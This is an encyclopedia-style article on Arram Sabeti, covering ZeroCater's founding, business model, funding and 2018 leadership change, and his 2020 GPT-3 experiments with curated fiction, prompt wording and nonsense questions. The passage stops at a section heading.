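# Arram Sabeti: ZeroCater founder and early GPT-3 experimenter

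## Career at ZeroCater, investing, and access to GPT-3 in 2020

Arram Sabeti is a San Francisco entrepreneur, angel investor and artist. In 2009 he founded ZeroCater, a company that arranges meals for offices, and ran it until 2018. In July 2020 he got early access to GPT-3, a language model from the AI company OpenAI, and published a series of experiments with it that journalists quoted widely.

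### From Justin.tv to other companies' lunches

In 2008, Sabeti sold everything he owned and moved to San Francisco to start a company, though he did not yet know what kind, according to *About Me*, a short career summary on his website. According to IdeaMensch's *Arram Sabeti*, an undated interview from ZeroCater's early years, he nearly ran out of money and scooped ice cream at Ben & Jerry's for two weeks before he found work at Justin.tv, the live video site that later grew into Twitch.

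Sabeti was Justin.tv's fifth employee. He took out the trash, tested the website and ordered the lunches. He told Madison Alworth of the news channel Cheddar in 2018 that he had joined partly to look for a start-up idea, and he found one in the lunch orders. The staff grew from nine people to thirty, some of them vegetarian or vegan, and deliveries came late or wrong. He kept a list of restaurants and order dates in an Excel file, and his boss mentioned that a friend at another company wanted to see it. According to Business Insider India's *This founder went from scooping ice cream to running a $250 million startup* (2018), Sabeti met that company's office manager, learned that she found ordering lunch as stressful as he did, and offered to do it for her. He then asked for introductions to more office managers. Within three months the side business paid him more than his salary, and he quit.

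These accounts differ slightly on dates. Sabeti says he spent twenty months at Justin.tv, while Business Insider India says two years. Xconomy's *Cater2me, ZeroCater Bring Food-Truck Lunch To Startups* (2012) dates his decision to work for himself to 2010, not 2009. The profile aggregator me.sh lists ZeroCater from October 2009 and the Justin.tv job until January 2010. An aggregator is weak evidence, but its dates would reconcile the others, with Sabeti starting the business in late 2009 and making it his full-time job three months later.

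### How the go-between worked

ZeroCater connected offices that wanted lunch with restaurants that wanted large orders. The office supplied a head count, a list of dietary restrictions and a delivery schedule. PYMNTS's *Online Catering Platforms Help Restaurants Reach Offices* gives the example of an order for 120 meals at noon every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, including ten vegetarian, two vegan and one gluten-free. ZeroCater drew up menus from its list of vendors, placed the orders and collected ratings from diners. Restaurants with poor ratings dropped off the list.

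ZeroCater made most of its money from the discount restaurants gave it. It charged clients the menu price and kept the difference, plus a processing fee, according to 7x7's *ZeroCater Takes the Pain Out of Ordering Your Company Lunch*. The average order at the time was $260. 7x7 did not report the size of the discount, but at 15 percent, the restaurant would get $221 and ZeroCater would get $39 plus the fee. Restaurants accepted the discount because the orders were large and likely to repeat. About 30 percent of the restaurants on ZeroCater's list did not officially deliver to anyone else. Restaurants also waste less food on catering because the orders come in before they buy the ingredients.

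By 2018, restaurants had to pass several stages to join ZeroCater. Its staff tried the food and talked to the owner, then placed a single order. If that went well, a small group of clients could order from the restaurant for a trial period while ZeroCater tracked the restaurant's delivery times and errors.

At first Sabeti had no special software and managed orders on a spreadsheet that eventually reached 500 columns. He later called this manual work probably the worst job he had ever had. Answering a question about founders without technical skills, the programmer Simon Willison (2013) gave ZeroCater as his favourite example. Willison wrote that Sabeti brought in a technical co-founder only once billing alone was taking more than 20 hours a week. Sabeti told IdeaMensch that trying to do everything alone for over a year was a mistake that had lost him a lot of growth.

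### Growth, funding and the "$250 million"

ZeroCater took part in the Winter 2011 batch of Y Combinator, a programme that invests small sums in young companies and coaches their founders. It then raised $1.5 million from investors including SV Angel, Keith Rabois and Yuri Milner. About six weeks after ZeroCater announced the funding, 7x7 reported that it had six staff and was providing 14,000 meals a month from 80 restaurants. IdeaMensch later reported 15 staff and nearly 200 client companies.

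In August 2015, ZeroCater announced that its sales since founding had passed $100 million. Sabeti wrote on the company's website that it had almost 100 people and served tens of thousands of meals a day, still on its original $1.5 million in funding. He told Food+Tech Connect, a food-industry publication, that the company had been short of people worth hiring, not capital, and that revenue had always grown fast enough to pay for the hiring. He also complained that reporters give far more attention to companies that raise a lot of money than to those that make a lot.

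Zerocater (2016), as the company now spelled its name, nevertheless announced another $4.1 million from Romulus Capital and Struck Capital and said it had over 1,000 client companies. On 1 May 2018 it raised $12 million in a Series B, a company's second main round of venture funding. Cleveland Avenue, the investment firm of former McDonald's chief executive Don Thompson, led the round. Justin Kan, who had encouraged Sabeti to start the business while the two were at Justin.tv, joined the board. By then the company worked with more than 500 restaurants, sold office snacks as well as meals, and planned to hire 100 people within the year.

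The $250 million figure reported around ZeroCater's Series B is its total sales over about nine years. Readers have often mistaken it for a valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, because Business Insider India's headline called ZeroCater a "$250 million startup". The press release behind the story, Zerocater's *Food tech startup plans to expand nationally* (2018), reports more than $250 million in sales on $5.6 million of outside capital. The body of the Business Insider India article also gives a quarter of a billion in sales to date.

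The figure also seems to count the full price of the food. Food+Tech Connect described the earlier $100 million milestone as $100 million in *orders*, and ZeroCater kept only its cut of each order. Its own revenue must have been much smaller, though none of these accounts gives a number. ZeroCater's 2016 announcement had also blurred this distinction by citing $100 million in sales and calling ZeroCater "a $100 million-plus company". Y Combinator included ZeroCater in its October 2018 list of its top companies by valuation, but the interview it published alongside the list gives no dollar figure.

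The announced rounds add up as follows.

| Date | Round | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Seed | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| August 2016 | Romulus and Struck | $4.1 million | $5.6 million |
| May 2018 | Series B | $12 million | $17.6 million |
| February 2023 | Series C | $15 million | $32.6 million |

The sums match what the company reported up to 2018, and Xconomy's *What's For Lunch* (2018) also gives a total of $17.6 million after the Series B. But when Zerocater (2023) announced the Series C, it put its total since Y Combinator at $38.5 million, $5.9 million more than the sum of the four rounds. Investments that the company never announced separately would explain the difference, but the announcement doesn't break down the total.

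### The handover in 2018

Sabeti was still chief executive when the Series B closed, but he stepped aside later that year, in September 2018 according to the entry on me.sh. His public explanation, one sentence in *About Me*, is that after nine years he "decided our COO could do the job better than me" and promoted the chief operating officer to replace him. He stayed on as chairman of the board.

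He did not name the COO, but he very likely meant Ali Sabeti, who was running the company within weeks of 17 October 2018, when Y Combinator published *Q&A with Ali Sabeti, CEO and Cofounder of ZeroCater*. The interview is inconsistent about who founded ZeroCater. Its title describes Ali Sabeti as a cofounder, but in the text the answer to "How many founders?" is one, Arram Sabeti, and Ali Sabeti refers to "our founder Arram". Y Combinator's directory entry for the company, *Zerocater*, also lists only Arram Sabeti, but gives his title as "Founder/CEO", which has been out of date since the handover.

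On balance, the evidence suggests that ZeroCater had one founder. The company's announcements name only Arram Sabeti. In an interview for Pulse 2.0's *Zerocater*, Ali Sabeti described working at Salesforce before ZeroCater, during years when Salesforce grew from about 5,000 employees to about 30,000. "Cofounder" may be a courtesy title, since start-ups sometimes give it to people who join after the founding. However, Willison mentioned a technical co-founder without giving a name.

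The pandemic emptied the offices that ZeroCater fed. The company responded with new products for workplaces where attendance changes from day to day. One of these, Cloud Cafe, lets employees order individual boxed meals through an app on the days they come in. According to Y Combinator's interview, ZeroCater had 250 employees in October 2018. Ashley Bowden (2023), writing for the technology news site Built In, reported a team of 35 in 2022 and around 240 in February 2023. If those counts are right, ZeroCater lost about six-sevenths of its staff and then returned to nearly its earlier size within a year. Restaurant Business, a trade magazine, drew on a company press release to report a smaller increase in staff, with the team "more than" doubling and revenue tripling. In the more recent but undated Pulse 2.0 interview, Ali Sabeti claimed about $100 million in annual recurring revenue across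 12 cities, more than $50 million raised in all, and an AI agent that plans catered events.

### Investing and art

Much less is on record about what Arram Sabeti did after ZeroCater. *About Me* describes him as "Artist, founder, and investor" and says he now gets to make art and work with founders who are starting companies. According to me.sh, he has been a self-employed angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies, since 2014. If so, he began investing on the side while still at ZeroCater.

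Sabeti names no investments and describes no particular artworks in *About Me*. Press coverage of ZeroCater and his GPT-3 experiments does not name any investments either. Investor databases publish such lists, but their entries are only leads unless a company or news outlet confirms them. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020) quotes him as a "developer and artist" and does not mention ZeroCater. "Developer" is an odd description, because Willison had held him up as an example of a founder who could not code.

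Sabeti was already interested in AI before he used GPT-3. Years earlier, when IdeaMensch asked what he would change about the world, he said he was "very optimistic about the future of general artificial intelligence" and only wished it would happen sooner.

### GPT-3 and the invitation-only API

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a piece of text. OpenAI described it in a research paper in May 2020. The model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Its predecessor, GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion.

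The size mattered because developers could often skip fine-tuning with GPT-3. Earlier models usually needed this further training on examples of a single task, which changes a model's parameters, to translate or answer questions well. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI's GPT-3*, an issue of a machine-learning newsletter, gives a simple example. A person types several questions marked "Q:", each followed by an answer marked "A:", then adds a new question and a bare "A:". GPT-3 continues the pattern with an answer, and its parameters stay the same. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who was also testing the model in 2020, wrote that one does not program GPT-3 in the normal way but "writes prompts to teach GPT-3 what one wants".

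OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let outsiders send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get a continuation back. They could not download the model itself. A few vetted organisations got access first, including the legal research firm Casetext and the study-aid company Quizlet. On 11 June 2020, according to Saylor Academy, OpenAI announced that anyone could request access. But in July, MIT Technology Review described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants in a private beta, a test period before general release, so that outside developers could help find out what the model was good for. OpenAI planned to turn it into a paid product later that year. The waiting list remained for some time afterwards; Max Read, in *AI Is Going to Put Posters Out of Business*, describes signing up after OpenAI had dropped it.

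Sabeti was one of the people who got early access to GPT-3. He opens his first post about the model, *GPT-3* (2020), by saying that he has access to the API and is "blown away". He does not explain how he got access.

The *prompt* is the text a person gives GPT-3 to continue. It can be an instruction, a title and a byline, a set of worked examples, or half a story. GPT-3 has no separate channel for commands, so the person has to convey what they want through the prompt itself.

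GPT-3 processes text in *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. To generate text, GPT-3 computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds, and the model does not revise tokens it has already added.

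The *context limit* is the most text the model can take into account at once. In Sabeti's experiments it was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. This limit covered both the prompt and the continuation, so a prompt of 1,800 tokens left room for only 248 more. Anyone who wanted a longer story had to cut or condense the earlier part, and GPT-3 could no longer use what had been removed.

*Temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The model gives every candidate token a score *s*. The probability of picking a token is exp(*s*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over all candidates, where *T* is the temperature. For three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 percent, so the model picks the top-scoring token far more often. At zero the formula would divide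 by zero, so by convention the model always picks the most likely token. Running the same prompt twice at zero should therefore produce more or less the same text. At higher temperatures the text can differ between runs, so a user who dislikes the first result can run the prompt again.

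## Hand-picked stories, songs and comedy written with GPT-3

Sabeti published his first samples on 9 July 2020 in the blog post *GPT-3*, whose full title describes the model as "eerily good at writing almost anything". He says he got it to write songs, stories, press releases, guitar tabs, interviews, essays and technical manuals, and he includes nine samples. The prompts are in bold, and he says GPT-3 wrote everything else.

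### The nine samples of 9 July

Most of the nine imitate a well-known writer or musician on an unlikely subject. Three are about Harry Potter: a rap in the style of Lil Wayne, a pop song in that of Taylor Swift, and a film-noir scene in that of the crime novelist Raymond Chandler. In the Chandler scene, Harry is a private detective in a ratty tweed suit who keeps one finger on a .38 while he broods over a photograph of a blonde. Then he goes outside and punches a stranger in the jaw. In a story after H. P. Lovecraft, the monster Nyarlathotep watches the last season of *Game of Thrones* and complains to his cult about the plot.

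The longest sample is a user manual for the flux capacitor, the device that makes time travel possible in the *Back to the Future* films. Its list of spare parts for travellers to pack includes six bobby pins, three empty beer cans, one chicken and an optional cat. The tone stays deadpan for pages, but the instructions are inconsistent. The unit takes about 30 minutes to warm up in one sentence and is ready after about 15 seconds in the next.

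Other samples have similar flaws. An essay in the style of Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, reads smoothly but makes the nonsensical argument that theatres would never burn down if the law forbade shouting "fire" in them. A press release in which President Kanye West moves the capital to Disneyland includes a numbered list that starts at 2 and three stray uses of the word "Advertisement". GPT-3 had learned from web pages, and here it reproduced their clutter along with their prose.

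Sabeti said he sometimes had to click "generate" a few times, and that in about two thirds of the examples he picked the best of a few tries. If that fraction refers to the samples he published, about six of the nine were chosen this way and the rest were first attempts. He had also chosen which samples to include, since he introduced the nine as "some of my favorites", and he did not say how many other prompts he had tried. Generating several outputs and publishing the preferred ones is called *curation*. It lets a reader see what GPT-3 could produce, but not how often it produced work of that quality.

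He kept posting through the summer. For *Are Humans Intelligent? A Salty AI Op-Ed* he asked GPT-3 for an essay in which an AI doubts that humans can think, and again picked the best responses. The essay defines intelligence as "whatever humans do" and calls the brain the worst computer in the known universe. In August he gave GPT-3 part of Wikipedia's page on the events of 2020 in the United States and let it fill in the rest of the year. In the continuation, the presidential election is cancelled, the constitution is suspended and North Korea bombs Honolulu. The text then turns into an encyclopedia entry for a Brad Meltzer thriller. Sabeti labelled the piece a joke and said he knew GPT-3 couldn't predict the future because the first thing he had tried to generate was winning lottery numbers.

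### Building longer pieces line by line

For longer work, Sabeti switched from generating a whole text at once to generating a few sentences at a time. He kept or deleted them, then generated the next few from everything he had kept.

He first tried this on a science fiction story, "The Eye of Thuban". The prompt described a novel mixing the film-maker Hayao Miyazaki with the Culture books of Iain M. Banks, in a far future of thousands of inhabited worlds and intelligent ships. Sabeti deleted a passage when it contradicted something earlier, such as which planet a character was on, or when it bored him. The work took around four hours.

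The story eventually reached GPT-3's context limit, and from then on Sabeti had to delete text from the top to make room at the bottom. He thought this was probably why the science fiction slowly turned into fantasy. That is plausible, since the instruction to write science fiction was at the very top and would have been among the first text deleted.

The plot wanders. Vega, a girl who wants to be a star pilot, meets a boy who shows her a jewel in an underground room. She asks why it has two holes, and he replies that such jewels have six. An alien tells her that she has a gift and that evil forces want it. Two chapters later, another stranger tells her that she is the Eye of Thuban, which until then was the jewel. Sabeti conceded that the story is "full of tropes". He gave it the byline "By GPT-3 and Arram Sabeti", which is fair because GPT-3 generated the text and he steered it.

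The Dr. Seuss poems about Elon Musk were harder to produce. In *Elon Musk By Dr. Seuss (GPT-3)*, Sabeti reports spending several hours on trial and error and deleting far more lines than before, because the model was not very good at rhyming. This is probably because GPT-3 processes tokens, not letters or sounds, so its input doesn't necessarily show that two words rhyme. The prompt for the longest poem asked for an ABAB rhyme scheme. The result pairs "Musk" with "such" and "cool" with "soon", and Sabeti called the structure "inconsistent at best".

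Sabeti also gave GPT-3 more help with these poems than with the earlier pieces. He put a couple of real Dr. Seuss poems into the prompt as examples, without reprinting them in the post, and sometimes changed the prompt partway through to introduce a new theme. He also supplied much of the subject matter. The prompt for the longest poem lists rockets, electric cars, flamethrowers, brain chips, Mars, late-night tweets and Musk's fight with the SEC, the American financial regulator, and the poem covers nearly all of them. GPT-3 came up with Sabeti's favorite line, in which Musk threatens to send his Mars rovers "to red planet you".

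Comedy was the easiest form. *Jerry Seinfeld and Eddie Murphy Talk Shit About San Francisco* began with a one-sentence prompt about rents, crime and homelessness. Sabeti picked the funniest continuations, a sentence or two at a time, but found almost all of them funny and coherent. Seinfeld soon starts comparing the city to excrement, and does so sixty-eight times by Sabeti's later count. Sabeti attributed the repetition to a "self reinforcing cycle". Each line he accepted became part of the text that GPT-3 had to continue, so every mention made another one more likely. This would be a defect in an essay, but in a sketch the repetition and exaggeration are the joke. *Why GPT-3 is Good for Comedy* argues more generally that audiences forgive a break in logic if it gets a laugh.

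That second post contains a sketch in which Peter Thiel begs Larry Page not to take questions from the public on Reddit. Sabeti had prompted GPT-3 for a stand-up show about running a company, with Elon Musk as a third performer, but Musk has no lines and running a company hardly comes up. Sabeti had the most trouble getting GPT-3 to change the scene or stop. He typed "Larry leaves the room" himself, and near the end he raised the presence penalty, a setting that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. GPT-3 generated the words apart from the prompts, but Sabeti also worked as an editor, saving funny lines that did not fit where they came up and putting them back in later.

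### "Barry" and the size of a choice

*AI Fan Fiction or: Barry by Terry Pratchett*, from August 2020, gives the clearest account of the method. Sabeti wrote a script that showed him twelve continuations at a time. If he liked one, the script added it to the story and sent the longer text back to GPT-3 for twelve more. If he liked none, he asked for another twelve. He compared the process to an old text adventure game that never runs out of material, and thought it was about as much fun as a good television show.

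"Barry" imitates the comic fantasy novelist Terry Pratchett, whose Death is a skeleton who speaks in capital letters. Death comes for a man, who protests that he isn't ready. Death answers, "THERE IS NO READINESS, ONLY PUNCTUALITY". The man says he died of cold in a summer flood, but the story is inconsistent about whether there was no flood or he started it himself to meet Death. He then takes over Death's job and the name Barry, because it sounds friendly. The old Death decides to be called Doug, and the two walk off together in the rain.

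GPT-3 was better at producing a next event than at following a plan, so the ending took the most work. Early in the story, Sabeti seldom needed a second batch of suggestions. Towards the end, he averaged 5 to 10 regenerations per decision, or 60 to 120 suggestions at twelve per batch. He said this was mostly because he wanted the story to go in a particular direction, and only partly because the options were poor. He also wanted to finish before he reached the context limit. For longer stories, he considered having GPT-3 condense earlier sections into short summaries and keeping those in the prompt.

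Information theory gives a rough measure of how much he contributed by choosing. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and less if some options are near-duplicates or obviously hopeless.

- One of 12: log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits
- One of 60: log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits
- One of 120: log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits

English prose carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so even choosing from 120 suggestions adds only about as much information as a seven-letter word, while the passage Sabeti chose might run to several lines. He does not say how many choices "Barry" took. Fifty choices would total about 180 bits if he had twelve options each time and 345 bits if he had 120, which is as much information as a sentence or two of prose.

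So his statement that he "didn't write a single word of the story" beyond the prompt is literally true, and by this measure GPT-3 supplied nearly all of the text. But a few bits of selection can change a story considerably if they come at the right point. Suppose only 1 percent of GPT-3's continuations would move the story towards the ending Sabeti wants. A batch of twelve then has an 11 percent chance of containing at least one, and a set of 120 has a 70 percent chance. Patient selection can therefore make a rare output look like the model's normal behaviour, and give a story a direction it would seldom have taken otherwise.

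The prompt also contributed. Sabeti says he started from a title and a first sentence. If the title was already "Barry", GPT-3 had the name from the start, and the joke about the new Death's name is partly his.

Sabeti called his ban on adding or editing words an "artificial handicap", which he had adopted to show what the model could do. Often a continuation was almost right, or one line from him would have opened up a better direction, so the ban was needlessly strict for writing fiction. The demonstration was also less strict than it sounds, because he could reject as many continuations as he liked.

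### Original or copied?

Some lines in "The Eye of Thuban" struck Sabeti as improbably good, including one about night birds chirping "as if practicing for dawn". He googled phrases from the story about a dozen times and found no direct copying.

This is decent evidence against wholesale plagiarism but weak evidence against occasional borrowing. If one phrase in ten were a copy, twelve searches on randomly chosen phrases would still miss every copy 28 percent of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Sabeti probably did better than random, since he would naturally have checked the lines that seemed too good. But a web search finds only exact wording on indexed pages, so it would miss a close paraphrase or a sentence from a book that nobody had put online.

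Another of his pieces fails the same test badly. In *AI Tim Ferriss Interviews AI Marcus Aurelius*, he took questions from a book by the podcaster Tim Ferriss and had GPT-3 answer as the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. Asked for an example of Stoicism in daily life, the imaginary Marcus recommends starting the morning by expecting to meet "meddling, ungrateful, arrogant, dishonest" people. He adds that wrongdoers share in the divine and that people exist to work together, like the upper and lower rows of teeth. The speech is about 145 words long and matches, almost word for word, the opening of Book 2 of the *Meditations* in Gregory Hays's modern English translation.

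In his introduction to the piece, Sabeti credits GPT-3 with everything except the prompts, but Marcus Aurelius wrote this passage and Hays translated it into English. People quote it so often that it very likely appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, and after the first few words, the most likely continuation was the rest of the quotation. Curation may also have contributed, because someone who picks the best of several answers will tend to favour a polished passage by a good translator over text the model composed itself.

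Some of the interview goes beyond recitation. GPT-3's Marcus enjoys *The Sopranos*, has just ordered a Moleskine notebook and is reading a recent self-help book about Stoicism. He also says that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it is not yet present, which is an argument from Epicurus, the founder of a rival school. GPT-3 had evidently learned what ancient philosophers sound like in English but was less reliable about who said what.

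MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* said that even the model's successes read "more like cut-and-paste jobs than original compositions". That description fits the speech about meddling people, but it is a poor fit for Lovecraft's monster fuming at a television finale, which could not have been copied whole from anywhere.

### Press coverage and suspicions of a hoax

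Sabeti's tweet "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future" spread the most widely. MIT Technology Review opened its article with the line, saying it pretty much summed up the reaction on social media. Two days later, Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) used it to illustrate a response it called "nothing short of ecstatic". But Axios also warned that GPT-3 quickly loses coherence when a text runs past a few paragraphs, as happened in "The Eye of Thuban", and MIT Technology Review quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much."

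Literary Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems* reprinted most of the Chandler scene but considered it much weaker than the Musk poems, which it called Sabeti's best prompt. This preference is a little surprising, because GPT-3 failed at the form most plainly in the poems. Literary Hub also directed readers to the experiments of Gwern Branwen, whose website keeps copies of Sabeti's first post and the Seuss poems. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up of early projects, listed Sabeti's work under music.

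A friend who read the first post thought it was a joke and assumed that Sabeti had written all of it himself. In a later essay, *The Generative Age*, Sabeti recalls that disbelief was the main reaction when he began sharing GPT-3's text, and that most people suspected a hoax. This rests on his account alone, and he gives no numbers. The suspicion would explain why he repeats in post after post that he wrote only the prompts.

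By emphasizing that GPT-3 wrote the texts, Sabeti answered people who suspected a human author, but he also drew attention away from his own role as editor. He mentioned that role each time, usually within a sentence or two of the claim about authorship, though the press did not report it. MIT Technology Review described texts "he had used the AI to generate", and Literary Hub explained that he wrote prompts for the AI to expand on. Neither mentioned that he had picked the best of several tries.

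That same month, Max Woolf, a programmer who had built tools for the earlier GPT-2, estimated how many of the joke tweets he generated with each model were usable. His estimate, which Willison (2020) quoted on 18 July, was 30 to 40 percent for GPT-3 and 5 to 10 percent for GPT-2. Woolf called this a massive improvement, but said the remaining failure rate of 60 to 70 percent was "patently unsuitable for a production application".

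Sabeti's disclosure roughly fits Woolf's estimate, despite the difference in tone. If he picked among several tries for two thirds of his examples, about one third were good enough the first time. The comparison is loose, because tweets are not screenplays and Sabeti wanted the best version, not just a usable one. But both men seem to have gotten good results about one time in three. At that rate, three tries give about a 70 percent chance of at least one success, which takes little effort for somebody writing a sketch for fun. If a company's software shows the first output straight to a customer, nobody can choose a better one beforehand.

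Woolf at least estimated the number of his failures. In his showcase posts, Sabeti says that he rejected text and roughly how hard he had to work, but he doesn't include the rejected text, so readers can't judge how much better the published pieces are than the average output. He addressed this problem in a later experiment with story openings by publishing the first five stories from each prompt, without choosing among them.

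## Counted tests of prompt wording and nonsense questions

In two experiments from July 2020, Sabeti counted GPT-3's results instead of choosing among them. One compared stories that GPT-3 wrote from slightly different prompts, and the other tested whether it could tell sensible questions from nonsensical ones. Both start from his argument in *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* that a failure shows only that a particular prompt didn't work, and that GPT-3 might still manage the task with another.

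### What a failure proves

The logic is sound. GPT-3 can do a task if at least one prompt gets it done, so one good result can establish that it can. Showing that it can't would require ruling out every possible prompt. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁹⁴ different prompts of only 20 tokens, and nobody will ever try more than a tiny fraction of them.

This also makes a claim of ability very hard to refute, because a believer can answer any reported failure by asking for a better prompt, and there is always another prompt to try. Successes can mislead too. A coherent page of fiction is hard to produce by luck, but a correct "yes" is easy, and a prompt can give away part of the answer. If only one wording in fifty works, a user has to be able to recognize a right answer to find that wording.

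A claim about how often prompts work is easier to test. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) keep the instructions fixed, paraphrase a question several ways, and measure the share of paraphrases that a model answers correctly. They call this share the question's accessibility, *A*. With *k* randomly chosen wordings, the chance that the model answers at least one correctly is 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ, and the chance that it answers all of them correctly is *A*ᵏ. If *A* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, these chances are 97 percent and 3 percent.

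Sabeti's argument is about the 97 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in five tries. Someone who asks once and acts on the reply gets a right answer half the time, and a business that needs five right answers in a row will almost never get them. Faghih and colleagues found that the choice of measure can also change which model looks better. About half the pairs of models with nearly the same average accessibility swapped places depending on whether one success in five was enough or all five tries had to succeed.

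### One story, four introductions

For the story test, Sabeti invented a title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik. He put one of four lines above them and kept everything else the same, including the settings. The first line introduced an "award winning" short story and the second just a short story. The third was "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and the fourth gave the source as fanfiction.net, a site where amateurs post fan fiction. Sabeti expected the quality of the stories to fall in that order.

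Sabeti published the first five stories from each prompt and thought the results matched his expectations. In one "award winning" story, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In a "fanfiction.net" story, children find long black things in the ground and their parents call scientists, who identify them as cockroaches. Sabeti noticed more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fan fiction.

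The likely reason is that GPT-3 continues a prompt with the kind of text that usually follows it. On the web, polished prose tends to follow "award winning" and careless prose tends to follow "plz". A clumsy story after "plz enjoy" is therefore a good prediction, and it reveals little about how well GPT-3 can write. This supports Sabeti's argument better than an outright failure would, because someone who saw only the clumsy stories would have no reason to suspect that GPT-3 could write better ones.

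The test is a weak measurement because it used only five stories per prompt, and Sabeti judged them himself, knowing which prompt had produced each one and which he expected to win. The groups also overlap in quality. The second fan-fiction story, about a hungry hunter with a can of beans who hears something squelching towards him, is more controlled than the third "award winning" story, most of which is one rambling sentence about death.

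Sabeti left out 4 of GPT-3's 24 outputs that weren't stories, such as a summary or a copyright notice, so "the first five results" means the first five stories. He doesn't say which prompts produced those four. If all four came from the same prompt, it produced a story only five times in nine. He also cut some very long sentences short, which could have hidden a fault that readers would have counted against a story.

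A blind rating would have fixed most of this with little effort. Readers could have ranked the five "award winning" stories and the five from "fanfiction.net" together without seeing the prompts. If the prompt made no difference, the "award winning" stories would have had a 1 in 252 chance of taking all five top places. So even ten stories could have given good evidence for the most extreme comparison, though not for the order of all four prompts.

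### From "three bonks in a quoit" to "yo be real"

The second experiment built on one by Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with access to the same beta. Lacker wanted to know how close GPT-3 was to passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), he found that it did well on common sense and trivia. He then asked it nonsense questions, and it answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It also answered yes when he asked whether it understood these questions.

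Lacker had used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contains five sensible questions, each with a straight answer. Nothing in it suggested that a question could be rejected. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that "it's all about the prelude before the conversation". He rewrote the prompt to describe a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then began rejecting such questions. Lacker links to this demonstration in his post and acknowledges that his own prompt had no nonsense examples.

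Gwern named prompts like this *uncertainty prompts*. They tell the model, with examples, to give a set reply to questions it should not answer. Cammarata told Sabeti that he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti looked for cases where the method failed. Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) uses a longer prompt with eight sensible questions and five nonsensical ones. He added a test question to the end, recorded the reply, then replaced the question with the next one. He set the temperature to zero so that GPT-3 always chose the most likely token.

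OpenAI's interface could also display the probabilities of tokens that GPT-3 had not picked. With Cammarata's prompt and the question about bonks, GPT-3 began its rejection with the token "yo", which had a probability of 35.91 percent. The runner-up was "A", with 17.50 percent. When Sabeti typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 continued with an invented answer, "A quoit has two bonks."

The two-to-one lead is weaker evidence than Sabeti suggested when he took it to mean that GPT-3 was "pretty sure" the question was nonsense. The set reply always starts with the same token, while a real answer can start with "A", "There", a number or many other tokens, which split the remaining probability. At temperature zero, GPT-3 can therefore choose "yo" even when the other openings are more likely in total. At a temperature of 1, the same prompt would have produced "yo" only about 36 percent of the time.

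The probabilities were more useful for finding faults in the prompt. When Sabeti asked how a computer hard drive works, GPT-3 replied "yo be real", again with about twice the probability of the runner-up. But when he made the reply start with "A", it correctly explained that a hard drive stores data with a magnetic field. He then noticed that both examples in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and how a radio works. GPT-3 then answered the hard-drive question, and "yo" was no longer among its ten most likely first tokens.

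### The tallies

Sabeti scored GPT-3 on whether it treated a question as sensible, regardless of the answer it gave. It recognised 29 of 36 sensible questions and 14 of 15 nonsensical ones. The post shows three fewer questions than he counted.

| Group | Sabeti's tally | Among the questions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder or less common questions | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
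| Physically impossible | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Unknowable | 5 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| **All sensible questions** | **29 of 36** | **27 of 34** |
| Random characters | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Invented words in correct grammar | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Real words without meaning | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Category errors | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| **All nonsensical questions** | **14 of 15** | **13 of 14** |

The gaps look like omissions from the write-up. In each of the three groups with a missing question, the tally adds up if GPT-3 classified that question correctly. Sabeti also reports that GPT-3 gave wrong answers to four of the six physically impossible questions. In three of the five answers shown, it wrongly claimed that a human can ride a mouse, that a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars.

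The perfect score on common questions includes the hard-drive question after the repair. Without the repair, the score would be 9 of 10 on common questions and 28 of 36 overall. Sabeti discloses this, but the repaired result is weak evidence because "How does a radio work?" is nearly the same question about a different machine.

GPT-3 missed only one of the nonsensical questions, "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", for which it gave the formula for the area. Sabeti excused the mistake because people make it too. He also counted a rejection of "How many kidneys does a pencil have?" as correct, although the answer is zero. He then checked that GPT-3 was not rejecting sensible questions that resembled these. It correctly said how many eyes a chicken and a spider have and how many kidneys a cow has, and it answered two geometry questions properly.

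### Eight questions outside the score

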